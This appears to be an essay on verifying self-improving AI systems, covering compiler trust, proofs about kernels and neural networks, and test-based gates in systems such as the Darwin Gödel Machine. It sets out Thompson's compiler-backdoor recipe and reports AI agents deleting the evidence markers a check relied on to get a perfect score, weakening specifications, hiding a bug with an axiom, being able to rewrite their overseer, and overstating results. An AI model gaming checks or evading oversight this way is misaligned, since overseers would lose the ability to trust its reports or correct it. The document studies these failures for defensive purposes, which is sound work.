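The original seL4 proof was about C code, so a faulty compiler could still turn it into a faulty kernel. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an extreme version of this problem in a 1984 lecture. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so each version translates the source code of the next. Thompson explained how someone could use this to hide a trap:

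1. Add code that makes the compiler recognise the program that checks passwords, and insert a secret password when translating it.
2. Add code that makes the compiler recognise its own source code, and insert both additions when translating that.
3. Compile the altered compiler once, install it, and delete both additions from the source code.

Anyone can now read every line of the source code without finding the trap. But the installed compiler puts the trap into the next version, which puts it into the one after that. A gate that compared each version's source code with the previous version's would approve them all. An accidental fault could spread the same way if a compiler mistranslated the part of its own code that caused the mistake.

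Verifying a compiler's source code isn't enough to stop this. CompCert, a verified compiler for C, consists of about 6,000 lines of compiler and 32,000 lines of proof, plus definitions of the languages involved. But an unverified compiler still has to turn CompCert into a program that runs, and it could insert a trap at that step.

CakeML, a compiler for a version of the programming language ML, closes this gap. Its developers defined the compiler as a mathematical function inside HOL4, the proof assistant that Fallenstein and Kumar used. They then used HOL4 to apply the function to the compiler's own source code, as *Computational Logic* (2017) explains. This produced a working binary and a proof that the binary translates correctly. No existing compiler had translated the source code, so none could have inserted a trap. The developers finished this step in 2014, and CakeML now produces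 code for six processor families, according to *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025).

A verified compiler suits a self-rewriting system because one proof covers every program it translates. The system needs a new proof only when it changes the compiler.

But HOL4 is also a program, and an ordinary compiler translated it. A trap in that compiler could in principle make HOL4 accept a false theorem about CakeML. *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) points out that a buggy theorem prover might use its own bug to "prove" that it has none, so using a prover to verify itself doesn't remove the need to trust it. The question here is whether a program follows its rules of reasoning, whereas the problem in Löb's theorem was whether the rules themselves are sound.

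The CakeML compiler's correctness proof is checked in HOL4. CakeML's developers could compile HOL4 with CakeML in turn, but *Metamath Zero* (2019) reported that CakeML lacked features that HOL4 needs. A simpler prover written in CakeML could not handle much of the compiler's proof.

The alternative is to make the checker very small. It can be a few hundred lines long, as Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. People can read that much code closely. Separate teams can also write their own checkers and run the same proof through all of them, so a false theorem gets through only if every checker has a bug that lets it pass.

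### From the binary to the physical machine

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves its theorem about the compiled file, so the proof doesn't rely on trusting a compiler. The paper verifies xv6, a small teaching version of Unix whose 6,657 lines of code compile to 8,725 machine instructions. The proof starts from the official formal model of the RISC-V processor and covers eight processor cores running at once, the disk, and power cuts at any moment.

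The main theorem describes what can appear on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", for example, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. A computer that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem, which doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another.

The work uncovered 13 bugs, including 10 in the kernel. One of these survived because developers had tested xv6 only on QEMU, a program that imitates the hardware. QEMU starts with a certain memory feature switched on, so more testing on it would never have revealed the bug. Under the official RISC-V specification, the feature starts switched off, and on hardware that followed the specification, the kernel would have received signals that it couldn't handle.

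Another bug was in the processor model, which allowed one core to bring back a memory entry that another core had just deleted. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the bug because it blocked their proof, so they might have missed one that made the proof easier.

Even a correct model of a chip's design leaves out physical faults. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. One known method is to access a row of memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Engineers can reduce the danger by running the same calculation on two chips and comparing the results. If each chip makes an error at most once in a million calculations, and the errors are independent, both go wrong on the same calculation at most once in a trillion. Errors caused by a design flaw that both chips share would not be independent.

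It is also hard to know whether a proof describes the machine that is actually running. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* asks how anyone could confirm that a machine's wires and transistors match those in the proof. Users of a chatbot on a distant server can't even inspect the machine. The article concludes that guarantees about physical systems would need continuous inspections. Ammann also lists the problem as unsolved.

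### Proofs about neural networks

If the successor is a trained network, verifying the software that runs it isn't enough, because the network's behaviour depends on numbers set in training.

Verification tools for neural networks usually prove that every input in a given range leads to a certain kind of output. Suppose a neuron computes 2x − y and outputs zero if the result is negative. If x is between 0.9 and 1.1 and y is between 0.4 and 0.6, the output must be between 1.2 and 1.8. A tool can carry such ranges from layer to layer. If the final score for "cat" stays above all the others, every picture in the original range gets the label "cat", including pictures nobody has tested.

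The ranges tend to become too wide as they pass through more layers. If two neurons both output x and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but a tool that doesn't track that the two outputs are equal gets a range from −0.2 to 0.2. To recover precision, the tool can analyze the cases where each neuron is on or off separately, but every extra neuron doubles the number of combinations. Tools rule out most combinations without checking each one, though this gets harder as networks grow.

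In 2017, researchers at Stanford proved properties of experimental 300-neuron networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. One was that if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn. Tools have since checked narrower properties of much larger networks. The 2022 edition of an annual verification contest included an image classifier with about 138 million adjustable numbers, but teams only had to determine whether small changes to particular images could alter its answer. Eight teams entered the 2025 contest, which had 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

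Even modest guarantees are hard to get for language models. Scrivens's proven bound for a network the size of GPT-2, for example, covered only a few training steps.

A faster tool still couldn't prove that a network is beneficial, because benefit depends on what happens after the network produces its output. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on facts about the person who receives it and their world, none of which appear in the network. The rule could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs from the network's numbers.

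Replacing "harm" with something easier to measure, such as the number of hospital visits, has the same flaw as training an AI to make people smile. A capable AI could lower the number by persuading sick people to stay home.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues proposed to bridge the gap between a system's outputs and their effects. Their approach, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts:

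- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and how uncertain that description is.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For an AI that runs a power grid, the world model would describe power stations, cables and demand. The specification might limit the chance of a major blackout to 1 in 10,000 per year, and the verifier would check the AI's plans against both.

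The guarantee may come from checking the AI's outputs, so the AI itself can remain a black box. This would help with a line of successors, because a new version would need no more trust than the old one if the same verifier kept checking everything it did. But a seed AI's outputs include new versions of itself, and a verifier can check those only if somebody has specified what a good successor is.

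Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, the model can include its own uncertainty. If it has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a proof covering 1,000 steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least 90%. Second, an AI can be very dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and an AI that could do so would show that accurate models of the world are possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and using a world model at least means writing them down.

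The last reply is the strongest. The first requires a reliable estimate of how often the model is wrong, which is hard to get for situations that have never occurred. The second shows that an accurate model could exist, but perhaps only inside the AI, in a form people can't read.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares the proposal with what engineers prove today. The team behind the Perseverance rover verified that the landing software was free of certain internal bugs, but proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. For biological threats, the proposal is much further from what can be done today. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

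The first comment below the article objects that Dalrymple and colleagues never proposed to simulate whole bodies. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens, which requires a list of forbidden sequences rather than a model of human biology. This answers the article's criticism for known pathogens, but a newly designed virus would not be on the list, and recognising it as dangerous would require much of the missing biology.

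*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, supports using AI to write verified software. But it argues that this can't replace work on making AI itself safe, because a developer who built only verified tools would lose to those building generally capable AI.

By 2026 Dalrymple had accepted part of this. In *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said the aim was to keep an unsafe AI in a secure container and release only outputs that come with proofs, and had never been to prove an AI safe. Ideally, each problem would have exactly one correct answer, so that the AI could not hide anything in its choice of answer. A request for a face mask might specify its cost, weight and efficiency, followed by about 50 rules for breaking ties. Dalrymple estimated that such tasks make up 5% to 12% of the economy. He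 no longer expected countries to agree to use powerful AI only in this way.

### What AI provers have made cheaper

Kaashoek and Zeldovich verified xv6, a kernel slightly smaller than seL4, in 102 days, including the time they spent building their framework. AI agents wrote almost 1.3 million lines of definitions and proof. The researchers didn't need to inspect the proofs, because the proof assistant Rocq checked them. When the researchers changed the kernel and recompiled it, an agent repaired all the proofs within several hours. The two projects proved different things, but that difference alone can't explain such a large drop from the 12 person-years spent on seL4.

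Prices for smaller tasks have also fallen. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), a Claude model turned a written proof into 1,938 lines that Isabelle could check, for $139 in fees, or about 7 cents a line. seL4 cost roughly $15 a line. The comparison is inexact because some lines are harder than others and the fees don't include the time people spent reviewing the work.

Donaldson dates the change to the leading models of late 2025. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds the programme that Dalrymple founded, had planned to pay for specialised AI to write such proofs. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that ARIA dropped the plan because general models were likely to gain the necessary skills anyway.

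Large projects remained harder than single proofs. In *Vero* (2026), a test of agents' ability to build verified software, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but finished whole projects less often. Slow proof repair would also limit a seed AI that rewrites itself many times. If repairing the proofs took three hours per rewrite, a million rewrites in a row would take more than 300 years.

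The cost of writing specifications has fallen far more than the difficulty of getting them right. *SpecAgent* (2026) describes an AI system that writes formal specifications of programs for about 62 cents in model fees. By contrast, people took five months to write the specifications for one security program and complete its proof. However, an AI may base a specification on what the code does instead of what its users want, and such a specification could require the program to keep its bugs. *FM-Agent* (2026) finds that an earlier system has this weakness of basing specifications on the code.

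In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls checking specifications the central bottleneck, because only the user knows what the user meant. In his example, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Experts rated it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automatic test found the error by checking whether the specification rejected wrong answers.

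AI can help people with this kind of checking. In a study of 15 professional developers, a tool called TiCoder showed them examples on which possible programs disagreed and asked which results they wanted. The share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. For a similar purpose, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had agents try to prove rough specifications and learned from where the proofs failed.

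Even so, revising specifications was the slowest part of their project. Early on, agents sometimes changed a specification to make its proof easier, or even made it meaningless, so the researchers put specifications and proofs in separate files, with clear rules about which ones an agent could edit. In another case, an agent added an axiom that hid a bug. Near the end, the researchers found that their theorem about surviving crashes was empty because it assumed that the computer started with a fresh disk after every crash. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that they hadn't fully read. Rocq had accepted the proof because the reasoning was valid. To prevent these problems, a seed AI's gate would have to stop whatever proposes the rewrites from changing the specification or axioms.

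Progress on modelling the world has been slower still. Dalrymple said in 2026 that his former programme's work on world models was still almost all theory, and that useful tools were due at the end of 2027. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI systems could learn models precise enough for proofs, and cites early methods for measuring how far a learned model differs from its environment. But Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, points out that a model that predicts well isn't necessarily safe to rely on, because errors elsewhere, such as in a system's observations or memory, can still lead to dangerous decisions. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* predicted in 2024 that AI would help more with proving theorems than with modelling the world, and so far that has been true.

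## Accepting rewrites on test results

Programs that rewrite their own code already exist, and they evaluate each rewrite by running tests. Most are coding agents, which combine a language model with ordinary software called a scaffold. The scaffold gives the model instructions, along with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. Because the scaffold is code, a coding agent can edit its own scaffold.

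### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known of these programs comes from *Darwin Gödel Machine* by Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025). It starts with one simple agent built on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. Its main test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real Python projects. According to *UTBoost* (2025), 93 professional developers screened the problems for fair tests and clear descriptions. A repair must make certain failing tests pass without breaking others that already passed.

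Each round has six steps:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive of earlier agents. High scores raise an agent's chance of selection and existing offspring lower it, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent tries ten benchmark problems. If it doesn't run, or can no longer edit code, the system discards it.
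5. Otherwise it tries 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks in the archive's top two then tries another 140.
6. The new agent joins the archive with its score.

The fourth step is a lenient gate. A new agent enters the archive if it can edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Still, only 51% of the new agents passed.

The system drops the Gödel machine's requirement that each rewrite be proved worthwhile. Zhang and colleagues argue that nobody can supply such proofs in practice. Even a tool for running tests may not help, for example, because its usefulness depends on how the language model was trained, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another.

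A benchmark score also covers less than the proof would, because it measures only how the agent did on the problems it has just tried, not how good its later rewrites will be. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume that an agent that codes better should also be better at improving itself, since rewriting a coding agent is a coding task.

### What the archive and the rewriting contributed

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench problems it tried, up from 20%. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, and repeated both experiments with parts of the design removed:

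| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes every rewrite | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most, because without it one poor rewrite became the starting point for all later ones and progress nearly stopped. The best agent on SWE-bench had two ancestors that scored worse than their parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have ended that lineage.

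The fourth row separates the effect of self-improvement from that of ordinary search. The system gained 30 percentage points on SWE-bench when improved agents did the rewriting and 19 when the original agent wrote every rewrite, so using improved agents added 11 points. Three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so differences of eight points or more probably aren't due to luck.

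However, luck did inflate the top scores. The 38% score on Polyglot comes from the 50 problems the system used to pick its best agent. That agent solved 30.7% of the whole benchmark, while the starting agent did equally well on both sets. The highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, so a gate should retest the winner on fresh problems.

Some of the gains carried over to other language models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19% of the SWE-bench problems and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. But the Polyglot agent, which had evolved to work with OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the starting agent by only slightly more than one point with either version of Claude. Zhang and colleagues take these results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but most of the Polyglot agent's advantage seems to have been specific to o3-mini.

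The language model was frozen, so the rewrites affected only the tools, instructions and working methods around it, and the gate never had to test a new model. Typical improvements were a tool for replacing a single piece of text instead of a whole file, and a routine that made several attempts at a problem and chose the best. The agents also couldn't change the benchmark, the archive's rules or the way the system chose parents.

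The results were good for their time but not exceptional. The 50% score roughly matched that of the best human-designed open-source agent. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), the best systems had passed 50% on SWE-bench Verified by late 2024 and passed 70% a year later.

### The Self-Improving Coding Agent

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), which appeared a month before the Darwin Gödel Machine, describes a simpler system. It also keeps an archive, but the best agent so far always writes the next rewrite. The system ranks agents by a score that gives half its weight to accuracy and a quarter each to low cost and speed. Saving 30 seconds per problem raises the score as much as solving another 5% of the problems, so a faster agent can outscore a more accurate one.

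Over 15 rewrites, at a cost of about $7,000, the system's accuracy on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. The thirteenth rewrite cut accuracy from 44% to 27%, and the fourteenth produced the peak. With only 50 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, so the test can detect a large drop but can't reliably rank agents a few points apart.

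Robeyns and colleagues say that the five-minute limit on each problem probably held down the early scores, and that much of the initial improvement came from faster and cheaper file editing. This resembles the earlier example of a timed test in which a slow but correct answer counts as a failure, although the faster agents don't seem to have sacrificed correct answers for speed.

The system hardly improved on difficult mathematics and science questions. The o3-mini model alone scored 87% and 79% on the two sets of questions, while the whole system averaged 76%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the added reasoning steps interrupted the model's own reasoning.

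The system also includes an overseer, a language model that checks on the running agent every 30 seconds and can stop it. But the agent could rewrite the overseer's code, and the benchmarks did not measure how well the overseer worked, so a rewrite that weakened it could have passed.

### When a good score makes a poor ancestor

The Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent both choose parents by score, on the assumption that a high-scoring agent will have good descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by comparing the scores each system used to choose parents with the best results the agents' descendants later achieved. A correlation of 1 would mean that the scores predicted those results perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot for the Darwin Gödel Machine,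 and 0.44 and 0.27 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead rates each agent by pooling its test results with those of all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves six problems out of ten, but its two offspring solve only three each. Together the three agents solve 12 out of 30, or 40%. Agent B solves only four, but its offspring solve six and seven, making 17 out of 30, or 57%. A rule based on the agents' own scores would favour A as the next parent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B. Its ratings correlated with the descendants' best results at 0.78 and 0.63, after Wang and colleagues removed the test results that would have made the comparison circular.

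In a comparison with equal numbers of tests, all three systems started from an agent that solved 40% of 60 SWE-bench problems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, the Darwin Gödel Machine 53.3% and the Self-Improving Coding Agent 50%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine solved only two more problems than the Darwin Gödel Machine, but it used less than half as much computing time. A longer run on all 500 problems raised its score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent solved 40.1% of problems from a related benchmark that the system had never seen, compared with 34.8% for its starting version.

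These results show a weakness in any gate that tests only one generation. Such a gate can measure what a successor does now, but the outcome of a long series of rewrites also depends on what that successor will build. A rewrite might improve an agent's coding while making it worse at diagnosing its own faults, and the damage would appear only in later versions. A test of the first version could miss this even if every answer was graded accurately.

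Wang and colleagues prove that perfect knowledge of how good an agent's descendants would be is enough to reproduce the Gödel machine's choices. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that each rewrite uses one unit of a fixed budget while proofs use none, and that tests can be repeated under the same conditions. In practice, the system has to create descendants and run them before it can judge their ancestor. That is reasonable in a sealed test environment, but much less so for a seed AI already at work in the world, where a bad descendant could do harm before its results counted against the ancestor.

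Later systems give the agent more control over the process. Hyperagents, the system that learned to skip certificate checks in the experiment described earlier, can rewrite the method it uses to rewrite itself. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports that the system developed ways to measure its performance and diagnose its faults without being told to. These abilities are useful, but they bring the agent closer to writing its own tests.

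### A perfect score without a repair

The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a clear example of a rewrite that passed a test by defeating the test's purpose. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a very long history, it sometimes wrote out a command and its results as plain text without running anything. It once reported passing six tests that it had never started. Zhang and colleagues had the Darwin Gödel Machine work on fixing this fault.

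The agent's software wrote special markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. A separate check searched the model's own text for those markers, since their presence there meant that the model was imitating a tool. Agents could earn up to two points on each of three problems, and the final score was the average.

Over 150 rounds, one agent partly solved the problem and scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging, and later versions removed made-up results from the text. Another line reached a perfect score of 2.0 after only two rewrites. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers the check relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the model could still invent results without the check detecting them.

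The agents could not see the check's code while they were rewriting themselves. Hiding it helped, as Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see the code. But hiding the code was not enough here because the check relied on evidence that the agent's own code produced.

The archive would not have corrected the mistake by itself. The system selects high-scoring agents as parents more often, so an agent that cheats its way to a perfect score is likely to be chosen to produce later rewrites.

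### Agents that write their own tests

An agent can also pass its own tests without trying to cheat. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models to write programs that played five Atari games. In each of ten rounds, a model could change both its program and the tests for it. The researchers separately measured how well the program played under conditions the model never saw, such as controls that sometimes repeated the previous move.

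All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 played worse than a program that moved at random. GPT-5.5's tests gave its program for the game Seaquest a perfect score, but the program earned no points in the hidden games. A model's mistake about a game can end up in both the program and the tests. In other cases, a model found a good strategy and later overwrote it, and its tests did not detect the loss.

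Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on gates that rely only on what the agent can see. Let α be the chance that the gate rejects a good rewrite and β its false acceptance rate. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV

TV, the total variation distance, measures how different good and bad rewrites look. It is 0 if they look exactly alike and 1 if the evidence always separates them. The gate accepts good rewrites with probability 1 − α and bad ones with probability β. The inequality follows because these probabilities can't differ by more than TV. If TV is 0.2, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.8. More careful reasoning about the same evidence can't lower that minimum. An outside test can lower it, but only if it makes good and bad rewrites easier to tell apart.

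Other experiments suggest that agents' own checks are often this weak. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) counted 168 cases in which a program lost more than half its performance at the game Seaquest, and the program's own checks missed 52% of them. In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, the checks missed 89% of failures, but in the game Craftax they caught all eight failures of the same severity as those in Seaquest.

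A stronger checker helps, but not enough for a long series of rewrites. *Verification Mirage* (2026) studied language models that answered questions about medical images and revised their answers after a model checked them. Over five turns, the ordinary checker accepted a wrong answer in 88% of the cases where the first answer was wrong. An improved checker reduced this to 43%. The error budgets calculated earlier for a thousand rewrites require rates thousands of times lower.

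A test can also fail because of a programming mistake. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) reports one in a system for detecting faked medical images. A five-character error made the old and new versions tie in every comparison, and because the gate accepted ties, every proposal passed for a whole batch of runs. The main evaluation used different code and continued to give normal scores, so it did not reveal the fault.

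### A robot that kept passing its tests

Tests are harder to write for robots than for code, because somebody has to decide from sensors or a simulation whether an action succeeded. Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, let coding agents improve a simulated kitchen robot for 123 rounds. The robot's main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge.

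The gate was stricter than those of the coding systems. It first replayed the exact failure that a change was meant to fix, then compared the old and new versions in fresh scenes and on a task that the agent writing the changes never saw. The agents could not alter these tests. Changes passed repeatedly, but the robot never completed the fridge task.

Some of the tests were wrong. One test counted the robot as having reached an object if it was within a sphere around the object, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. A change that helped the robot find the top shelf passed every test in round 36 and worked well at first, but the robot had trouble finding the shelf again once other parts of the system had changed and it was viewing the shelf from different positions. The robot sometimes succeeded at a simpler task, placing an object in a sink, but mostly because the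 object happened to fall in after the robot let go.

People had to repair the tests and other supporting software about twice for every change the gate accepted. Better tests alone would not have solved the task, because the robot's vision software could find shelves but could not tell which one was on top. The study is a single long run without a control group, but it shows that a gate can keep accepting local improvements while the system makes no progress on its actual task.

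Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* that an automatic check of a robot's grip can miss whatever its sensors don't record. If the robot then learns from the mistaken result, it will repeat and strengthen the faulty action.

### Losing safety while gaining ability

The coding agents kept the same language model throughout, but a system that retrains its model can lose safety habits that its developers trained into it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) measured the safety of language models before and after they trained on data they had generated themselves. Every model became less safe, and the losses accumulated gradually with each step of training.

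A gate can miss a gradual decline because each rewrite may cause a loss too small to notice, especially if the gate compares a successor only with its immediate predecessor. Suppose the gate lets safety scores fall by up to 1% at each rewrite to allow for noise in the test. After 100 rewrites, a system could have lost 63% of its original score without ever failing. Comparing every version with the first one as well would reveal the decline much sooner.

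Tests showing that a system has kept its abilities also do not establish that it has stayed safe. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which methods that reduced forgetting did not reliably preserve safe behaviour. Stronger penalties for unsafe behaviour sometimes made the system less successful at its tasks.

### Fixing the tests and keeping them out of reach

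The failures suggest several working rules, some of which researchers have tried. One is to settle the evaluation before any rewriting begins. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system that writes checking programs for AI agents' work, divided its tasks in advance into one group for developing changes, another for choosing among them and a third for the final test. An automatic filter rejected changes that mentioned a particular task. Of 32 rounds of proposed changes, only four produced one that the researchers kept.

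The rule also applies to changes to the gate itself. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reports a proposal to add two criteria to a verifier and change how it combined its scores. On a separate set of cases, the average accuracy measure fell from 0.375 to −0.021, so the system kept the old verifier. The proposed verifier might well have been accepted if its own criteria had been used to judge it.

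The rule is easy to break by accident. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) reports gains of about 35 percentage points on the tasks used to evaluate a robot agent, and slightly larger gains on a separate final set. No person intervened during a run, but the researchers redesigned the procedure between runs, and they made one set of changes after seeing a result from the final set. That set was therefore no longer completely fresh for the next version.

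Guo and colleagues tested a system in which the evaluation is also out of the agent's reach. Their gate played a fixed set of hidden games with the old and new programs, and rejected the new one if it was clearly worse. The agent learned only whether the new program had passed. If it failed, the system restored both the old program and the old tests. In the game Breakout, the gate raised the average final score for all six models tested. With Gemini 3 Flash, the score rose from 7.9 to 30.0.

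Revealing the hidden scores did not help any of the six models and seemed to hurt most of them. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro averaged 35.1 when the scores were hidden and 12.7 when it could see them, though its results varied widely between runs. A numerical score gives the agent something to aim at and reveals much more than a yes or no.

A smaller comparison, in which every setup made the same number of proposals, suggests that the main benefit came from being able to restore the old version, rather than from keeping the test games hidden. Without any gate, four models averaged 7.7 points. A gate that used the agents' own tests and restored the old version after a failure raised the average to 13.9. Using the hidden games raised it to 15.4, so the first gate achieved about four fifths of that gain.

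The hidden test could also be wrong. In one longer run, the gate accepted a new program that scored 14.2 on the test over an old one that scored 12.7, although real performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8 with the change. The gate then rejected the next 19 proposals, so the system avoided further losses but also stopped improving.

Even a secret test becomes less reliable if the system uses it often enough. Zhou and colleagues warn that once a test's results influence later proposals, it can't also serve as a held-out final test. They recommend fresh tests or statistical corrections for repeated use, and independent comparisons whenever a system revises its own verifier. For robots, these measures are still mostly recommendations.

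### Retesting old properties and keeping old versions

Before accepting a change, two robot systems described by Zhou and colleagues, RPG and HarnessPAI, rerun tasks the robot could already do. *MedForge-RSI* added a check that rejects a whole batch of accepted changes if the system suddenly becomes much better or worse at recognising either real or fake images. This can catch changes that are harmless separately but harmful together. *MedForge-RSI* also tests the gate by rerunning the unchanged version on questions it is known to answer correctly. If that version gets fewer than 70% right, the system treats the round's results as unreliable.

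Retesting for safety is less established. Robeyns and colleagues suggested safety tests that every agent would have to pass before making the next rewrite, but their benchmarks measured only ability, cost and speed. Zhang and colleagues similarly proposed including safety in the Darwin Gödel Machine's score. Their experiment with made-up tool results shows why such a score is not enough if an agent can raise it by removing the evidence it is based on.

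Zhou and colleagues also recommend recording the assumptions behind each safety test, so that the system can repeat only the tests whose assumptions a rewrite has changed. Repeating every physical test after every rewrite may be impractical. But it may be hard to predict which assumptions a rewrite affects.

Keeping earlier versions has the best experimental support. It made the largest difference in both the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablations and the equal comparison by Guo and colleagues. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps weak agents because they may have strong descendants, while the gate for the Atari programs returns to an earlier version only to avoid a loss. *Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (2026) describes a compromise for robots, in which the system accepts a small decline but returns to the best earlier version if the new one succeeds at least two fewer times in a batch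 of trials.

The agents in these experiments ran in sealed environments or simulations, so restoring a copy of the files undid almost everything. Luo and colleagues note that restoring a robot's software doesn't repair an object it has broken. Even a version that the gate rejects can cause damage, because the robot has to try it first. Zhou and colleagues therefore include both rejected trials and the versions that pass in the total risk of self-improvement.

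## Checking a model that its predecessor helped to build

Coding agents that rewrite their own software keep the same language model, while AI companies replace the model itself. By late 2026, these companies' models were doing much of the work of building the next ones, though people still set the goals and decided whether to release each new model.

### How much of the work AI does

The most detailed account by a company is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. By May 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude was writing over 80% of the code the company merged into its software, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the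 evaluation nonprofit METR, calculated that if the new code was as good and concise as the old, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

Claude did best when people had already set the goal and the measure of success. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI, and asks the model to make the program as fast as possible without failing certain checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

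Deciding what to try next was harder for the models. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful turn, showed several models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic considered choosing goals the main gap between Claude and a system that could design its own successor.

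Tests on whole research problems also found a gap. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the problem, even though they already knew of the method. In another test, by Kirgis and colleagues (2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists creativity and judgement among the things agents lack.

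Even so, development was speeding up. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

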